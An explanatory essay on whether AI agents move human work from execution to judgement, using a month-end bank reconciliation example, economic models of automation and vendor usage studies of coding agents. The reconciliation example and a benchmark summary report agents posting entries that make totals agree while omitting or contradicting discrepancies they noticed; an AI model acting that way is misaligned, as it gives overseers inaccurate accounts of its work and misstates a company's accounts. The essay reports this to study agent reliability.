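# AI agents and the shift of human work from execution to judgement

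## What AI agents do and what the claim about judgement says

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and carries out many steps towards it by itself, using tools such as files, browsers and programs. The older and more familiar chat assistant answers questions or drafts text and leaves the next step to the person. Software developers adopted agents early to write, test and repair code, and other office workers have followed. In accounting, most of the demand is for help with closing the books each month, finding anomalies, and looking up policies and past decisions, according to a consultant interviewed for *Four AI agent use cases for finance teams* (2026), an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales.

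Many economists, managers and workers conclude from this that AI takes over carrying out tasks while people keep the higher part of the job, which is deciding what to do and why, and judging whether the result is any good. This conclusion combines several claims that need not all be true at once. Following a single task from beginning to end makes them easier to see.

### One reconciliation, from start to finish

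The task comes from *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. The study mentions an accountant who has never used Python, a programming language, but can tell the agent exactly which rules a Python script must enforce and catches the case that the script gets wrong at month-end close. Month-end close is the process of finishing a company's books for the month. A large part of it is reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same money and explaining every difference.

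Suppose that on 31 March the company's ledger shows $84,000 in its bank account, while the bank's statement shows $91,350. If the accountant asked a chat assistant about the difference, it would list the likely causes and might draft a script to match the two records line by line. She would then have to install Python, run the script and paste the error message back into the conversation. Someone who cannot program will often give up at this point.

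With an agent she opens up the folder and the accounting software and writes out the task:

- Match each ledger line to a bank line with the same amount and supplier, allowing three days between the dates.
- If a payment left the ledger in March but cleared the bank in April, list it and post nothing.
- Book any bank fees that the ledger lacks.
- Report separately any difference above $100 that has no explanation.
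- The job is finished when the two balances agree after these items.

The agent then works in a loop. The software around the AI model, which developers call a harness, sends the model these instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to open the bank statement. The harness opens it and sends back the contents, which the model uses to choose its next step. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of requesting another tool. In *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on month-end work, the model could choose among 91 tools for spreadsheets, PDFs, mail, code and accounting software, and could take up to 500 steps on a task. Everyday use involves far fewer steps. Anthropic counted about ten actions for each instruction a user typed, though sometimes over a hundred.

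The agent opens both files and writes a script, which fails on a date format it cannot read. The agent fixes the script and runs it again. It finds an $8,400 payment that cleared the bank on 2 April and a $50 fee missing from the ledger. It also finds two $1,000 payments to the same supplier, two days apart, only one of which is in the ledger. The agent treats the second payment as a duplicate and posts an entry showing that the supplier owes the company $1,000. The ledger balance is now $82,950, which equals the bank balance minus the $8,400 payment, so the job is finished by the accountant's test.

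When the accountant looks at the entry, she remembers that this supplier delivered twice that week. The second invoice was never recorded in the ledger, so the $1,000 is a cost and the agent's version overstates the March profit. Both versions make the balances agree, so a check on the totals could not have caught the mistake.

Agents do make errors of this kind. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, a summary by the company behind the test, describes how a model might notice a discrepancy and then omit or contradict it in the final journal entry, the record that changes the accounts. Of the nine models that Benchek and colleagues tested in July 2026, the best met 56.4% of the experts' marking criteria overall and 59.4% on reconciliation. None got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts. The experts had planted contradictions in the files,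 so agents may well do better in an ordinary month at an ordinary company, though nobody knows in advance which months will be ordinary.

### Execution, judgement and verification

Execution means carrying out a task once someone has decided on it. In the example, the agent did all of the execution when it opened the files, wrote and repaired the script, ran it and posted the entries. Judgement means deciding what to do, why, by which approach, and what counts as a good result, when nobody can simply look up the answer. Verification means checking whether finished work is correct and fit for its purpose, as the accountant did when she questioned the entry.

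Some of what a person tells an agent is knowledge rather than judgement. The instruction on how to treat a payment still on its way through the bank was knowledge, because any bookkeeping textbook explains it. Choosing the $100 cut-off took judgement, because a lower figure would give the accountant too many trivial items to check, a higher one would let small errors through, and how much either matters depends on the company. Anthropic makes roughly the same distinction. It classes what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done as planning decisions, and the choice of files, code and commands as execution decisions. It estimates that people make about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions in a typical session.

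In everyday speech, "judgement" covers both choosing goals and assessing whether a result meets them. The two are easy to confuse because the same accountant did both, but they require different things. Setting the rules required knowing what the company uses its figures for, while catching the bad entry required knowing what had happened in March and having the patience to open an entry when the totals already agreed.

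AI is also further along at applying a standard than at setting one. For each of their tasks, Benchek and colleagues had accountants write a list of criteria, nearly fourteen on average, and then had an AI model mark the agents' answers against it. The model's marks matched the majority view of three human experts on about 97% of 1,687 criteria, so once the criteria were written, the model could apply them about as reliably as the experts could. The accountants who wrote them had a median of eleven years in the profession. Real month-ends come without such a list, and nobody would have thought to write "treats the second $1,000 payment as a cost" before the problem turned up.

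Execution also involves many small judgements, which the division of work into deciding and doing tends to hide. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had agents build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch, and the best agent delivered a workbook that was both accurate and up to professional standards in only 16% of cases. Most of the numerical errors came from misread instructions or a lack of professional judgement. One agent, for example, compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it, so the comparison was invalid even though the subtraction was presumably correct.

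The accountant's agent made a choice of this sort when it classed the second payment as a duplicate. She had not knowingly handed over that decision; it came with the task. If she had let the entry stand, she would have deferred to the agent, accepting its choice on a matter that was hers to decide. So "people keep the decisions" must mean that people write the instructions and also notice the decisions agents make along the way, or at least the ones that matter.

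### A strong claim and a weak one

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2026) gives a popular statement of the claim in *AI Changed Work Forever in 2025*, an essay for Time magazine. He writes that almost every valuable task has three phases: asking the right question, execution, and evaluation. He argues that AI has become very good at execution, and that when something becomes cheap and plentiful, value moves to whatever people need alongside it, in this case good questions and sound evaluation. He therefore expects many workers to become "Chief Question Officers", whose main job is to know what to ask, why it matters, and whether the AI has succeeded.

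The strong claim is that people keep the decisions and their work becomes more skilled. The weak claim is only that workers spend less time doing the work and more time directing and checking it. This is a change in their task mix, the way their hours divide among kinds of task, and it doesn't imply that their work becomes more skilled or that they are really in charge.

The weak claim has an established history outside economics. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, traces it to cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that developed around the automated control systems of the 1980s. According to Hochstein, the field's central idea is that automation changes the kind of work people do, and creates some new work, without leaving them less to do.

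The weak claim can be true while the strong one is false. A year later, the same accountant might have forty proposed entries to approve before lunch and approve them all without opening one. Her timesheet would show a complete move from doing to checking, but her job would take less skill than the line-by-line matching she used to do, and the agent would in effect be deciding how the company books its costs.

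Brynjolfsson also doesn't treat the strong claim as a forecast that will come true by itself. The essay warns of a "Turing Trap", the temptation to use AI only to mimic and replace people, which would push down wages and concentrate power. The warning rests on a distinction between automation, where AI does a task in place of a person, and augmentation, where AI helps a person do it. Whether a change counts as automation or augmentation depends a good deal on how much of the work, and how many of the workers, one considers. In the example, the agent automated the matching of lines and augmented the month-end close. If one of a firm's four accountants can now direct all the reconciliations, the agent has augmented that accountant's work, but the other three will probably see the change as automation.

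Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) make a more guarded version of the claim in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. They argue that the human part of the work must move towards specification, verification and oversight, because simply pairing a person with an AI often gives worse results than the better of the two would get alone. This is more advice about how to design jobs than a description of how jobs are changing. They find the shift in experiments but, so far, hardly any sign of it in field data on the labour market.

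### Older forms of the idea

The split between deciding and doing is much older than AI. In *Shop Management* (1903), the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor wanted factories to move planning off the shop floor into a planning department, and had no doubt that separating "brain work" from manual labour lowered the cost of production. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the Marxist writer Harry Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. He saw it as a way for managers to take control of the work and make workers cheaper, and held that office work is divided in the same way.

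Taylor's planners and machinists were different people. With an agent, the division is between a person and a machine, so the accountant might do the planning. But Braverman's argument raises an awkward question for the strong claim. If a company can separate planning from execution, why would it leave the planning with everyone who used to execute, rather than give it to a few people?

Economists have a more encouraging precedent. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, proposed that computers replace workers in routine tasks and make them more productive at problem-solving and complex communication. Routine tasks are those a machine can do by following explicit rules, such as much of a bookkeeper's calculating. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the theory. From the 1970s on, routine work shrank and non-routine work grew, most of all in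 the industries computerising fastest, and the shift took place within occupations as well as between them. The strong claim predicts a similar shift for agents.

But the precedent depends on a limit to automation that has since shifted. Autor and colleagues classed solving novel problems and forming persuasive arguments as human work because, they said, nobody could yet write down the rules for them. An agent can now turn plain-language instructions into a working script without anyone writing down the rules of programming. If anything still protects human judgement from automation, it must be something other than the difficulty of putting it into code.

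In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. She found that designers of automated plants left operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and usually with monitoring the machine as well. Skills fade without use, and even a motivated person cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

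Some of this doesn't apply well here, because a ledger, unlike a chemical plant, doesn't change while someone examines it. An agent can also hand over only the items that need a person. The consultant in ICAEW's article presents this as the benefit, because the accountant clears the exceptions instead of checking every line. But the wrong entry in the example would not have been among the exceptions, since the agent had already explained it away. The accountant caught it because she knew the supplier from doing the sort of work that the agent now does.

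### What would have to be true

For the strong claim to hold, the answer to each of these questions would have to be yes:

- **Do people keep the decisions?** Writing the first instruction is not enough if the agent settles the rest and nobody looks.
- **Do they decide well?** A person can keep every decision and make poor ones, or wave through a confident wrong answer. If AI turned out to make some of these calls better than people do, companies would also have less reason to leave them with people.
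- **Does the skill last?** The accountant's eye for a bad entry came from years of reconciling by hand. Her successors may not get those years, and Hochstein, noting that Anthropic now hires fewer junior engineers, points out that senior ones have to come from somewhere.
- **Are as many people needed?** The work of the accountants who remain could become more interesting and better paid in a profession a quarter of its present size. Those who remained would have every reason to agree with the strong claim.

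## Economic theory: when cheaper execution makes judgement more valuable

Economists call two things complements when people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. For example, cheaper printers increase sales of ink. Brynjolfsson's case for the "Chief Question Officer" treats execution and judgement as complements, but economists applied the idea to automation well before agents existed. In a 2015 passage quoted in the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), David Autor wrote that when automation makes some steps of a process cheaper, faster or more reliable, this "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain".

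That leaves open which links remain human and who receives the extra value. A small example with made-up figures helps with both.

### One unit of work, before and after agents

Suppose a unit of output, such as a finished reconciliation, takes a person 0.8 hours of execution and 0.2 hours of judgement. Agents then cut execution to 0.08 hours, while judgement still takes 0.2. The unit now takes 0.28 hours instead of one, so output per hour rises about 3.6 times, and judgement makes up 71% of the working time instead of 20%. Each further halving of execution time would add less output than the last. Even if execution took no time at all, a person could finish only five units an hour, because each would still need 0.2 hours of judgement.

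The weak claim, that judgement becomes a larger share of people's work, follows from this arithmetic alone. Each unit gets the same amount of judgement as before, and nobody has become better at judging.

Cheaper execution makes an hour of judgement worth more only if good judgement is scarce. Suppose everyone earns $50 an hour, the unit sells for $50, and the agent costs nothing. Before agents, $40 of the price went to execution and $10 to judgement. With agents, execution costs $4. If the price stays at $50, the remaining $46 pays for 0.2 hours of judgement, or $230 an hour. But if many other people can judge just as well, competition will push the price down towards $14. Judgement then earns $50 an hour again, and customers get the whole gain.

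For cheaper execution to make judgement more valuable, the two also have to be complements, which isn't guaranteed. A company might have agents build ten versions of an advertisement, show them all to customers and keep whichever sells best. Cheap execution would then replace a judgement that somebody used to make.

### Prediction and judgement

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, asked which human work complements AI when the AI was mostly prediction software. In their work, prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a customer will pay. Judgement means working out what each possible outcome would be worth, and people have to do it wherever nobody can write the goal in code.

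The basic model in *Exploring the impact of artificial intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) has a safe action, which pays the same whatever happens, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. People who don't know the state choose the safe action, so better prediction leads to more risk-taking. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that this is how prediction raises productivity, though it may also make outcomes more variable.

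A company can let a new customer pay in 60 days, which is risky, or ask for the money upfront, which is safe. In a simple model that Agrawal and colleagues presented in 2018, applied to this choice, a machine either predicts with certainty whether the customer will pay or makes no prediction. Giving credit is the right choice in half of the cases it can predict, and the company asks for the money upfront in the cases it can't. If the machine can predict 20% of cases, the company gives credit in 10% of all cases. If it can predict 80%, the company gives credit in 40%.

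Suppose a salesperson sometimes knows things that the machine doesn't. She might know of a hidden cost, such as a customer who always pays but sends half the goods back. That knowledge is useful only where the company was about to give credit, and the share of such cases has risen from 10% to 40%. She might also know of a hidden opportunity, such as a customer who is about to open twenty shops. That is mostly useful where the company was going to play safe for lack of information, and the share of those cases has fallen from 80% to 20%. Better prediction has therefore made her more useful for spotting hidden costs and less useful for spotting hidden opportunities. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that not all human judgement will complement AI. They also show that people will hand some decisions to a machine even when human input would have improved them, which makes sense if judgement takes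 time and effort.

### Bicycles for the mind

Agents do more than predict, so a later model by the same economists fits them better. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) studies "cognitive tools", which include both computers and generative AI.

In the model, a person works on a task in rounds. In each round she may notice something worth improving. If she doesn't, the work ends. If she does, she chooses how much effort to put in, and the improvement succeeds with a probability that depends on her effort, her skill and her tool. A success is worth something only if she knows what to do with it. She therefore has three separate abilities:

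- Implementation skill is how much each unit of her effort achieves. It corresponds to skill in execution.
- Opportunity judgement is the probability that she notices something worth improving.
- Payoff judgement is the probability that she can turn a successful result into value. A doctor with payoff judgement knows which treatment a diagnosis calls for, and a writer with payoff judgement can tell whether a draft does its job.

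Agrawal and colleagues define a tool as something that makes success at least as likely at any level of effort, makes effort no more costly, and lowers what a little extra effort adds relative to its cost. They therefore assume, rather than find, that tools replace execution. From these assumptions, they derive that people with a tool put less effort into each improvement and are still better off.

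A better tool always makes opportunity judgement more valuable. Suppose that an improvement is worth 10 without the tool and 16 with it, after subtracting the cost of effort, and that a person keeps improving a task until they fail to notice an opportunity. Someone who notices an opportunity half the time makes one improvement per task on average, while someone who notices one four times out of five makes four. The tool is therefore worth 6 per task to the first person and 24 to the second. The same holds for any tool that makes each improvement worth more, because the gain is multiplied by the number of improvements.

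A better tool does not necessarily make payoff judgement more valuable. Payoff judgement turns successes into value, so it becomes more useful only if the person ends up with more successes. The tool makes success likelier at any given effort, but people respond by making less effort. Suppose an accountant gets 90% of her entries right by hand, and 85% with an agent whose work she only glances at. She may well be better off, given the hours she saves. But the more use she can make of a correct figure, the more she loses from the five-point drop, and the less the agent is worth to her. In the formula that Agrawal and colleagues use for their results on wages, the gain from the tool and the loss from reduced effort cancel exactly, so a better tool does not change the value of payoff judgement. In their example of a doctor with a diagnostic AI, success does become likelier, and a doctor who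 knows the treatments gains more than one who doesn't.

This seems to contradict the earlier result, in which judgement about hidden opportunities was the kind that lost value, but "opportunity" means different things in the two models. In the older model, it is a private reason to take a risk that the available information doesn't justify, and better information makes such reasons less necessary. In the newer model, it is another thing worth doing, and cheaper execution makes more things worth doing.

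The accountant with the $1,000 entry uses opportunity judgement if she notices that most of the month's differences come from one supplier's invoices and decides to fix the invoicing. Seeing that an entry the agent has posted is wrong is much closer to payoff judgement. People usually mean this second kind when they say that humans will "review the output", and in the model it does not necessarily become more valuable.

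In the model, AI tools at first reduce inequality between workers, because a tool gives twice the boost to someone with half the implementation skill. As tools improve, differences in opportunity judgement start to dominate and the gaps widen again, provided that workers differ enough in skill to begin with. Agrawal and colleagues cite a university debating competition in which the organisers gave an AI tool to randomly chosen students. Weaker debaters became clearer, while stronger ones improved in credibility and refutation. This fits the theory, though the scoring categories were not designed to separate execution from judgement.

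### The weakest step sets the value

The economist Michael Kremer made a related argument in his O-ring theory (1993), named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In O-ring production, the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step spoils the whole product.

Suppose a report's execution is 60% as good as it could be and its judgement 50%. If its value is the product of the two, the report is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3 of the maximum. Raising judgement to 90% would add 0.24. If agents bring execution to 100%, the same improvement in judgement adds 0.4, which is two-thirds more. Until judgement improves, the report's value stays at 0.5, because further work on the formatting or formulas can't raise it.

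*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time. A worker has a fixed number of hours to spread over several tasks, so when machines take over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on the rest. Gans and Goldfarb call this "focus", and because of it, labour income can rise when a firm automates part of a job. They conclude that the usual exposure indices, which add up the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do, will overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on each other like this.

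Alex Imas explains the model's formulas in plain terms in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Under these formulas, if an agent takes over four of a job's five equal tasks and does them exactly as well as the worker did, the worker has five times as long for the remaining task, does it five times as well, and produces five times the output. Even if the agent did each of its four tasks only about 67% as well, output would be no lower than before.

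These gains are large partly because the model assumes that quality grows in proportion to time. This is plausible for some work, but the accountant will not make the $100 cut-off five times better by thinking about it for five times as long. The general idea that people do better at the tasks they have left has some support from *Automation Enables Specialization*, a field experiment with supermarket cashiers. Cashiers who both scanned goods and took payment took longer over payments when they scanned faster, and when one of the two tasks was automated, they put more effort into the other. Scanning groceries is very different from exercising judgement, however. Where extra time doesn't improve a decision much, the gain has to come from handling more units, which depends on whether there is demand for them.

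Imas also argues that firms will try hardest to automate the last human task in a job. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm that automates one of a worker's twenty tasks still has to pay the worker, while a firm that automates the last remaining task saves the whole salary. Imas therefore thinks truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, should worry more than management consultants. One reader of the essay replied that consultants should worry too, because on this logic a worker's value keeps rising as tasks are automated, until only one is left and the whole job disappears at once.

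### When a firm gives away the steps that people do better

In the arguments so far, people keep the tasks they do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why a firm might give some of those tasks to AI anyway.

They model work as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also run several steps in a row, with a person checking only what comes out at the end. They call such a run a chain. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again until it gets it right, and each attempt costs the person one check. Their example has three steps, with costs in units of a worker's time:

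| Step | Doing it by hand | Checking one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| C | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, steps A and B are cheaper for the person to do. Step B costs 6 by hand, whereas checking AI attempts until one succeeds would cost 3.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 11.7. Only C is cheaper with AI, at 4 ÷ 0.9, or 4.4, which brings the total for all three steps to 35.4. If AI does all three steps, each attempt costs only the final check of 4. It succeeds about 26% of the time, so it needs almost four attempts on average, for a total of 15.6.

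The firm gives step B to the AI even though a person does it much better. If a person did B, the chain would break, and somebody would have to do or check the expensive step A separately. If B is where the real decision is made, the cheapest arrangement is still to let the AI get it wrong a few times and keep trying. This is a problem for the strong claim, because people can lose a decision they are better at making.

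The result depends on the final check. In the model, checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step, and the check catches every wrong result. Demirer and colleagues point out that chains would still be worthwhile if longer ones took somewhat longer to check. Missed errors matter more. In the example, 74% of attempts are wrong. If the checker let one wrong result in ten pass, about 7% of all attempts would be wrong but accepted, compared with 26% that are right, so more than a fifth of the firm's accepted work would be wrong. The accountant's reconciliation could go wrong in this way, since the balances agreed at the end and the mistake was in the middle.

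The order of steps matters too. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI at all. If the steps AI does fairly well are next to each other, AI does both in a chain, even though the job's exposure to AI is the same. Because a firm switches to longer chains only when AI becomes reliable enough, a long period of little change can end in a sudden reorganisation.

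Demirer and colleagues tested some of this on existing records of which tasks people give to AI. They found that AI-executed steps cluster, and that AI is more likely to do a given step when it also does the neighbouring ones. For most occupations they had to use a language model to order the tasks, but they found the same pattern in business processes that practitioners had documented in sequence.

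Their outlook for workers is less optimistic than that of the complements argument. As AI improves, they write, a firm might automate many steps and hire a single worker, possibly a less skilled one, to verify the output. Their model leaves open whether jobs become broader or narrower. Chains reduce the skill needed for the remaining tasks, which makes it cheaper to give one person many of them, but handing work between people may also become cheaper.

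### Delegation, checking and the value of expertise

If a person's work shrinks to giving instructions and checking results, her value depends on how well she does both. Quispe and Xu (2026) model this for programmers in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*. In their model, an agent's code is worth nothing to a developer who can neither specify what it should do nor verify that it does it, and verifying takes less effort for more able developers. The model therefore predicts that agents will let good programmers work in languages they don't know, without teaching them those languages.

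Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the month a developer first used Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Developers who had previously worked in few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with a wider range. The model predicts this difference because specialists have more languages left to try. But some developers probably installed the agent because they already planned a project in an unfamiliar language, so the size of the increase is weak evidence of the agent's effect.

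Anthropic's study of Claude Code, whose lead author is the economist Zoë Hitzig, makes a similar argument without a formal model. It argues that as people move from asking for help to delegating, the results depend more on how well they understand the problem. Of the sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, 15% ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, compared with between 28% and 33% for intermediate users and above. An AI model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so someone who writes clear instructions may look like an expert partly because the session went well.

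Most of the gain on that curve comes from moving from novice to intermediate, and deep mastery adds little. If a working grasp of the subject is enough, many people can supply the judgement that agents need, and the price of the unit in the example above falls towards $14. This makes agents useful to many people, but it also makes it less likely that any of them will earn $230 an hour. However, Quispe and Xu cite a model by Ide and Talamàs (2025) that gives a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. In that model, AI that works autonomously benefits the most knowledgeable workers, while AI that only assists benefits the least knowledgeable.

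Checking work takes time as well as knowledge. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so verification will come to limit growth. Value would then move to whoever can establish that the work is right and accept liability if it isn't.

Suppose that each unit in the worked example also needs 0.2 hours of checking, which raises the total from 0.28 hours to 0.48. Output per hour is then 2.1 times what it was before agents, instead of 3.6 times. Judgement takes 42% of the time instead of 71%, checking takes another 42%, and execution takes the rest. With this much checking, even instant execution would raise output to only 2.5 times the old level. At the agent's present speed, 0.72 hours of checking per unit would eliminate the whole gain. Something similar may already be happening in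 software. According to a summary in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), large gains on individual tasks only partly reach the final product because later human steps hold them up.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using another AI to do the checking is a tempting shortcut that creates false confidence, because AI systems tend to share blind spots. This is a reasonable worry about two copies of the same model, but it applies less obviously to a program that tests whether the balances agree. Such a program, however, can only check what someone thought to specify, which is how the duplicate payment got through.

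### From hours to jobs

The theory so far does not determine how many people will have work. When each unit takes less labour, employment depends on how many more units customers buy.

Assume that the price follows the labour hours in a unit, and that wages stay the same. Assume also that demand has a constant elasticity, e, which means that a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about e%. If agents reduce the hours per unit to 0.28 of what they were, the price also falls to 0.28 of its old level, and customers buy 0.28 to the power −e times as much. Multiplying that quantity by the 0.28 hours each unit takes gives total employment, which changes by a factor of 0.28 to the power (1 − e):

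| Elasticity of demand | Output | Employment | Employment if each unit needs 0.2 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.89 times | 0.53 times | 0.69 times |
| 1 | 3.57 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 6.75 times | 1.89 times | 1.44 times |

The last column uses 0.48 hours instead of 0.28. Slower checking reduces job losses where demand is weak and job gains where demand is strong.

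With an elasticity of 0.5, 47 people in a profession of 100 lose their jobs. The remaining 53 produce 1.89 times as many units as the full 100 did, and each unit still takes 0.2 hours of judgement. The total amount of judgement therefore rises by 89%, and each remaining job contains more of it than before.

The elasticity of demand differs between kinds of work. A company that closes its books twelve times a year is unlikely to do so much more often because it has become cheaper. If demand didn't respond at all, employment would fall to 28% of its old level. Demand for software may be much more elastic, since many small programs that nobody would have paid for become worth having. The effect on employment also depends on whether firms pass their savings on to customers. If a firm with little competition keeps its price the same, customers have no reason to buy more, and employment falls just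 as far, whatever the elasticity.

### Judgement from fewer people, or from the machine

The calculation still assumes that everyone who used to execute can also judge, and that every unit needs fresh judgement. Both assumptions are optimistic. If the firm instead split the work between specialists, as Taylor recommended for factories, it would have had 20 people deciding and 80 executing before agents. With an elasticity of 0.5, the 53 jobs left after agents would consist of 38 people who decide and 15 who run the agents. The firm would need almost twice as many deciders, but this would help the 80 only if they could become deciders themselves.

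A firm can also use one judgement many times. The accountant chooses the $100 cut-off once, and the agent applies it to every later reconciliation. If half the judgement in each unit can be reused this way, the time per unit falls to about 0.18 hours once the firm has written its rules, and with the same elasticity employment falls to 0.42 instead of 0.53. This is one reason to doubt that judgement will stay spread among the people who now do the work.

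Agrawal and colleagues extend their 2025 model to teams and find that as tools even out differences in implementation skill, control should tend to move to whoever judges best. In their example from journalism, desktop publishing moved control from typesetters to editors, and simpler publishing software later let individual writers run the whole process themselves.

The complements argument fails if AI's judgement becomes cheap too. Agrawal and colleagues have a reason to think this won't happen soon. They argue that full automation requires someone to fix the judgement in advance, in rules or in training, whereas a person can adapt to the case at hand. Small losses of flexibility add up because each missed opportunity also ends the work early. A person who notices each opportunity 80% of the time averages four improvements per task. A system that notices each one 60% of the time averages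 only 1.5, so each of its improvements would have to be worth about 2.7 times as much to match the person's total. Agrawal and colleagues also derive a paradox, that better tools make it harder for full automation to compete by making the people who use them more productive.

The paradox holds only if the tools improve and the automated system's judgement doesn't. With agents, the tools and the judgement both come from the same AI model. An agent that reads an error message and tries a different approach is adapting to the case at hand, if only in a small way, and there is no obvious reason for the gap in flexibility to stay constant while everything else improves. We need tests rather than theory to find out how well AI already makes judgement calls.

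The model's firmest finding is that a better tool always makes opportunity judgement more valuable. This assumes that the tool doesn't change how often a person notices opportunities, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The finding changes if AI can supply that judgement. Suppose the agent also suggests what to improve next, so that anyone using it finds an opportunity four times out of five. The observant person's result still rises from 40 to 64, but the less observant person's now rises from 10 to 64. The tool is worth 54 to the person with poor judgement and 24 to the one with good judgement, so it substitutes for good judgement instead of making it more valuable.

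In the worked example, too, if agents made judgement ten times faster along with execution, a unit would take 0.1 hours, output per hour would be ten times higher, and judgement would again take 20% of the time. Judgement's share of the work rises only while AI is worse at judging than at executing. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model the long run if AI catches up everywhere. In their model, data from automated tasks helps to automate others, and they derive the conditions under which automation eventually becomes complete. The last stretch of automation is always slow, so people would go on doing a shrinking share of tasks for a long time. Once capital accumulates as well, the economy grows explosively while wages stagnate.

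## Usage records: who plans and who executes when people work with agents

Vendors log each request a person makes to an agent and each action the agent takes in response. Four vendors have studied these logs or let academics study them. Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, Anthropic makes Claude Code, OpenAI makes a similar agent called Codex, and Perplexity, an AI search company, now also sells a general-purpose agent. Researchers can use the logs to count how much work people hand over and how long an agent runs before anyone steps in. They can also try to work out who decided what, though this takes more effort and leaves more room for error.

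In every case the vendor supplied data on its own product, and the transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot read them for themselves. Vendors have an interest in finding that their agents make people productive and leave them in charge. The counts are probably honest, but the findings depend a good deal on the choice of what to count.

### Cursor: more merged code, and more planning by experienced developers

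Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. Suproteem Sarkar, who teaches finance and applied AI at the University of Chicago, measured the effect by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the shared code. Companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became the default, according to Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary that Cursor published.

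According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that already used Cursor with eight that did not, to separate the agent's effect from ordinary growth. As a made-up example, if the Cursor users went from 100 merges a week to 150 while the others went from 100 to 108, the estimated effect would be 150 ÷ 108, or a 39% increase. With only eight organisations in the comparison group, a slow half-year at one or two of them could shift the result a good deal. Companies that signed up early for Cursor may also have been quick to adopt other tools. The extra code did not appear to be worse, since over the next six months developers reversed about the same share of changes as before and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly.

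A merged change is not yet a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates from data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers that three generations of AI coding tools together raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, but projects by 50% and releases by only 30%. The theory of the weakest step predicts roughly this if deciding what to release and checking it have not sped up much.

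Merge counts don't show who made the decisions, so Sarkar also looked at what developers typed. In a sample of 1,000 users, about 61% of conversations opened with a request to write code, and most of the others with a request for an explanation or a plan. Developers with 6.6 more years of experience were 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message before any code, and they accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate. Junior developers, however, accepted more from Cursor's older autocomplete feature, which suggests the next few lines as the developer types. Sarkar suggests that agents may shift software work from typing code to instructing and evaluating them.

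The acceptance figures fit that idea, but they also fit others, since a developer may accept code because it is right or because she hasn't checked it carefully. Schulz suggests that experienced developers may be better at using agents, more confident in their ability to evaluate code, or working on better-defined tasks. Only the second explanation has much to do with judgement in the sense of the strong claim, and confidence can be misplaced. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, though they are presumably no better at judging it.

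The planning result is ambiguous as well. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), developers making such requests ask the agent to draw up a plan. The experienced developer makes sure a plan exists and presumably reads it, but the agent may well write the first version. The effect is also small. At 1.6 points for every 6.6 years of experience, a developer would need about forty more years to be ten points more likely to plan first.

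Sarkar and Cursor later studied 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, when much stronger models came out. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Messages about complex tasks rose by 68% and messages about simple tasks by 22%. Developers took four to six weeks to start using the better models for harder work. Requests about architecture, meaning how the parts of a program fit together, rose by 52% and requests about code review by 51%, while requests about user interface styling rose by 15%. Melas-Kyriazi concludes that the developer's job is shifting to managing what the AI writes.

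If all these figures count messages in the same way, the mix of messages has shifted only modestly. For example, a category that started at 10% of messages and grew by 52% while the total grew by 44% would now make up 10.6%. The messages are all requests to the agent, so a rise in those about code review could mean that developers are reviewing more code or that they are having the agent review it.

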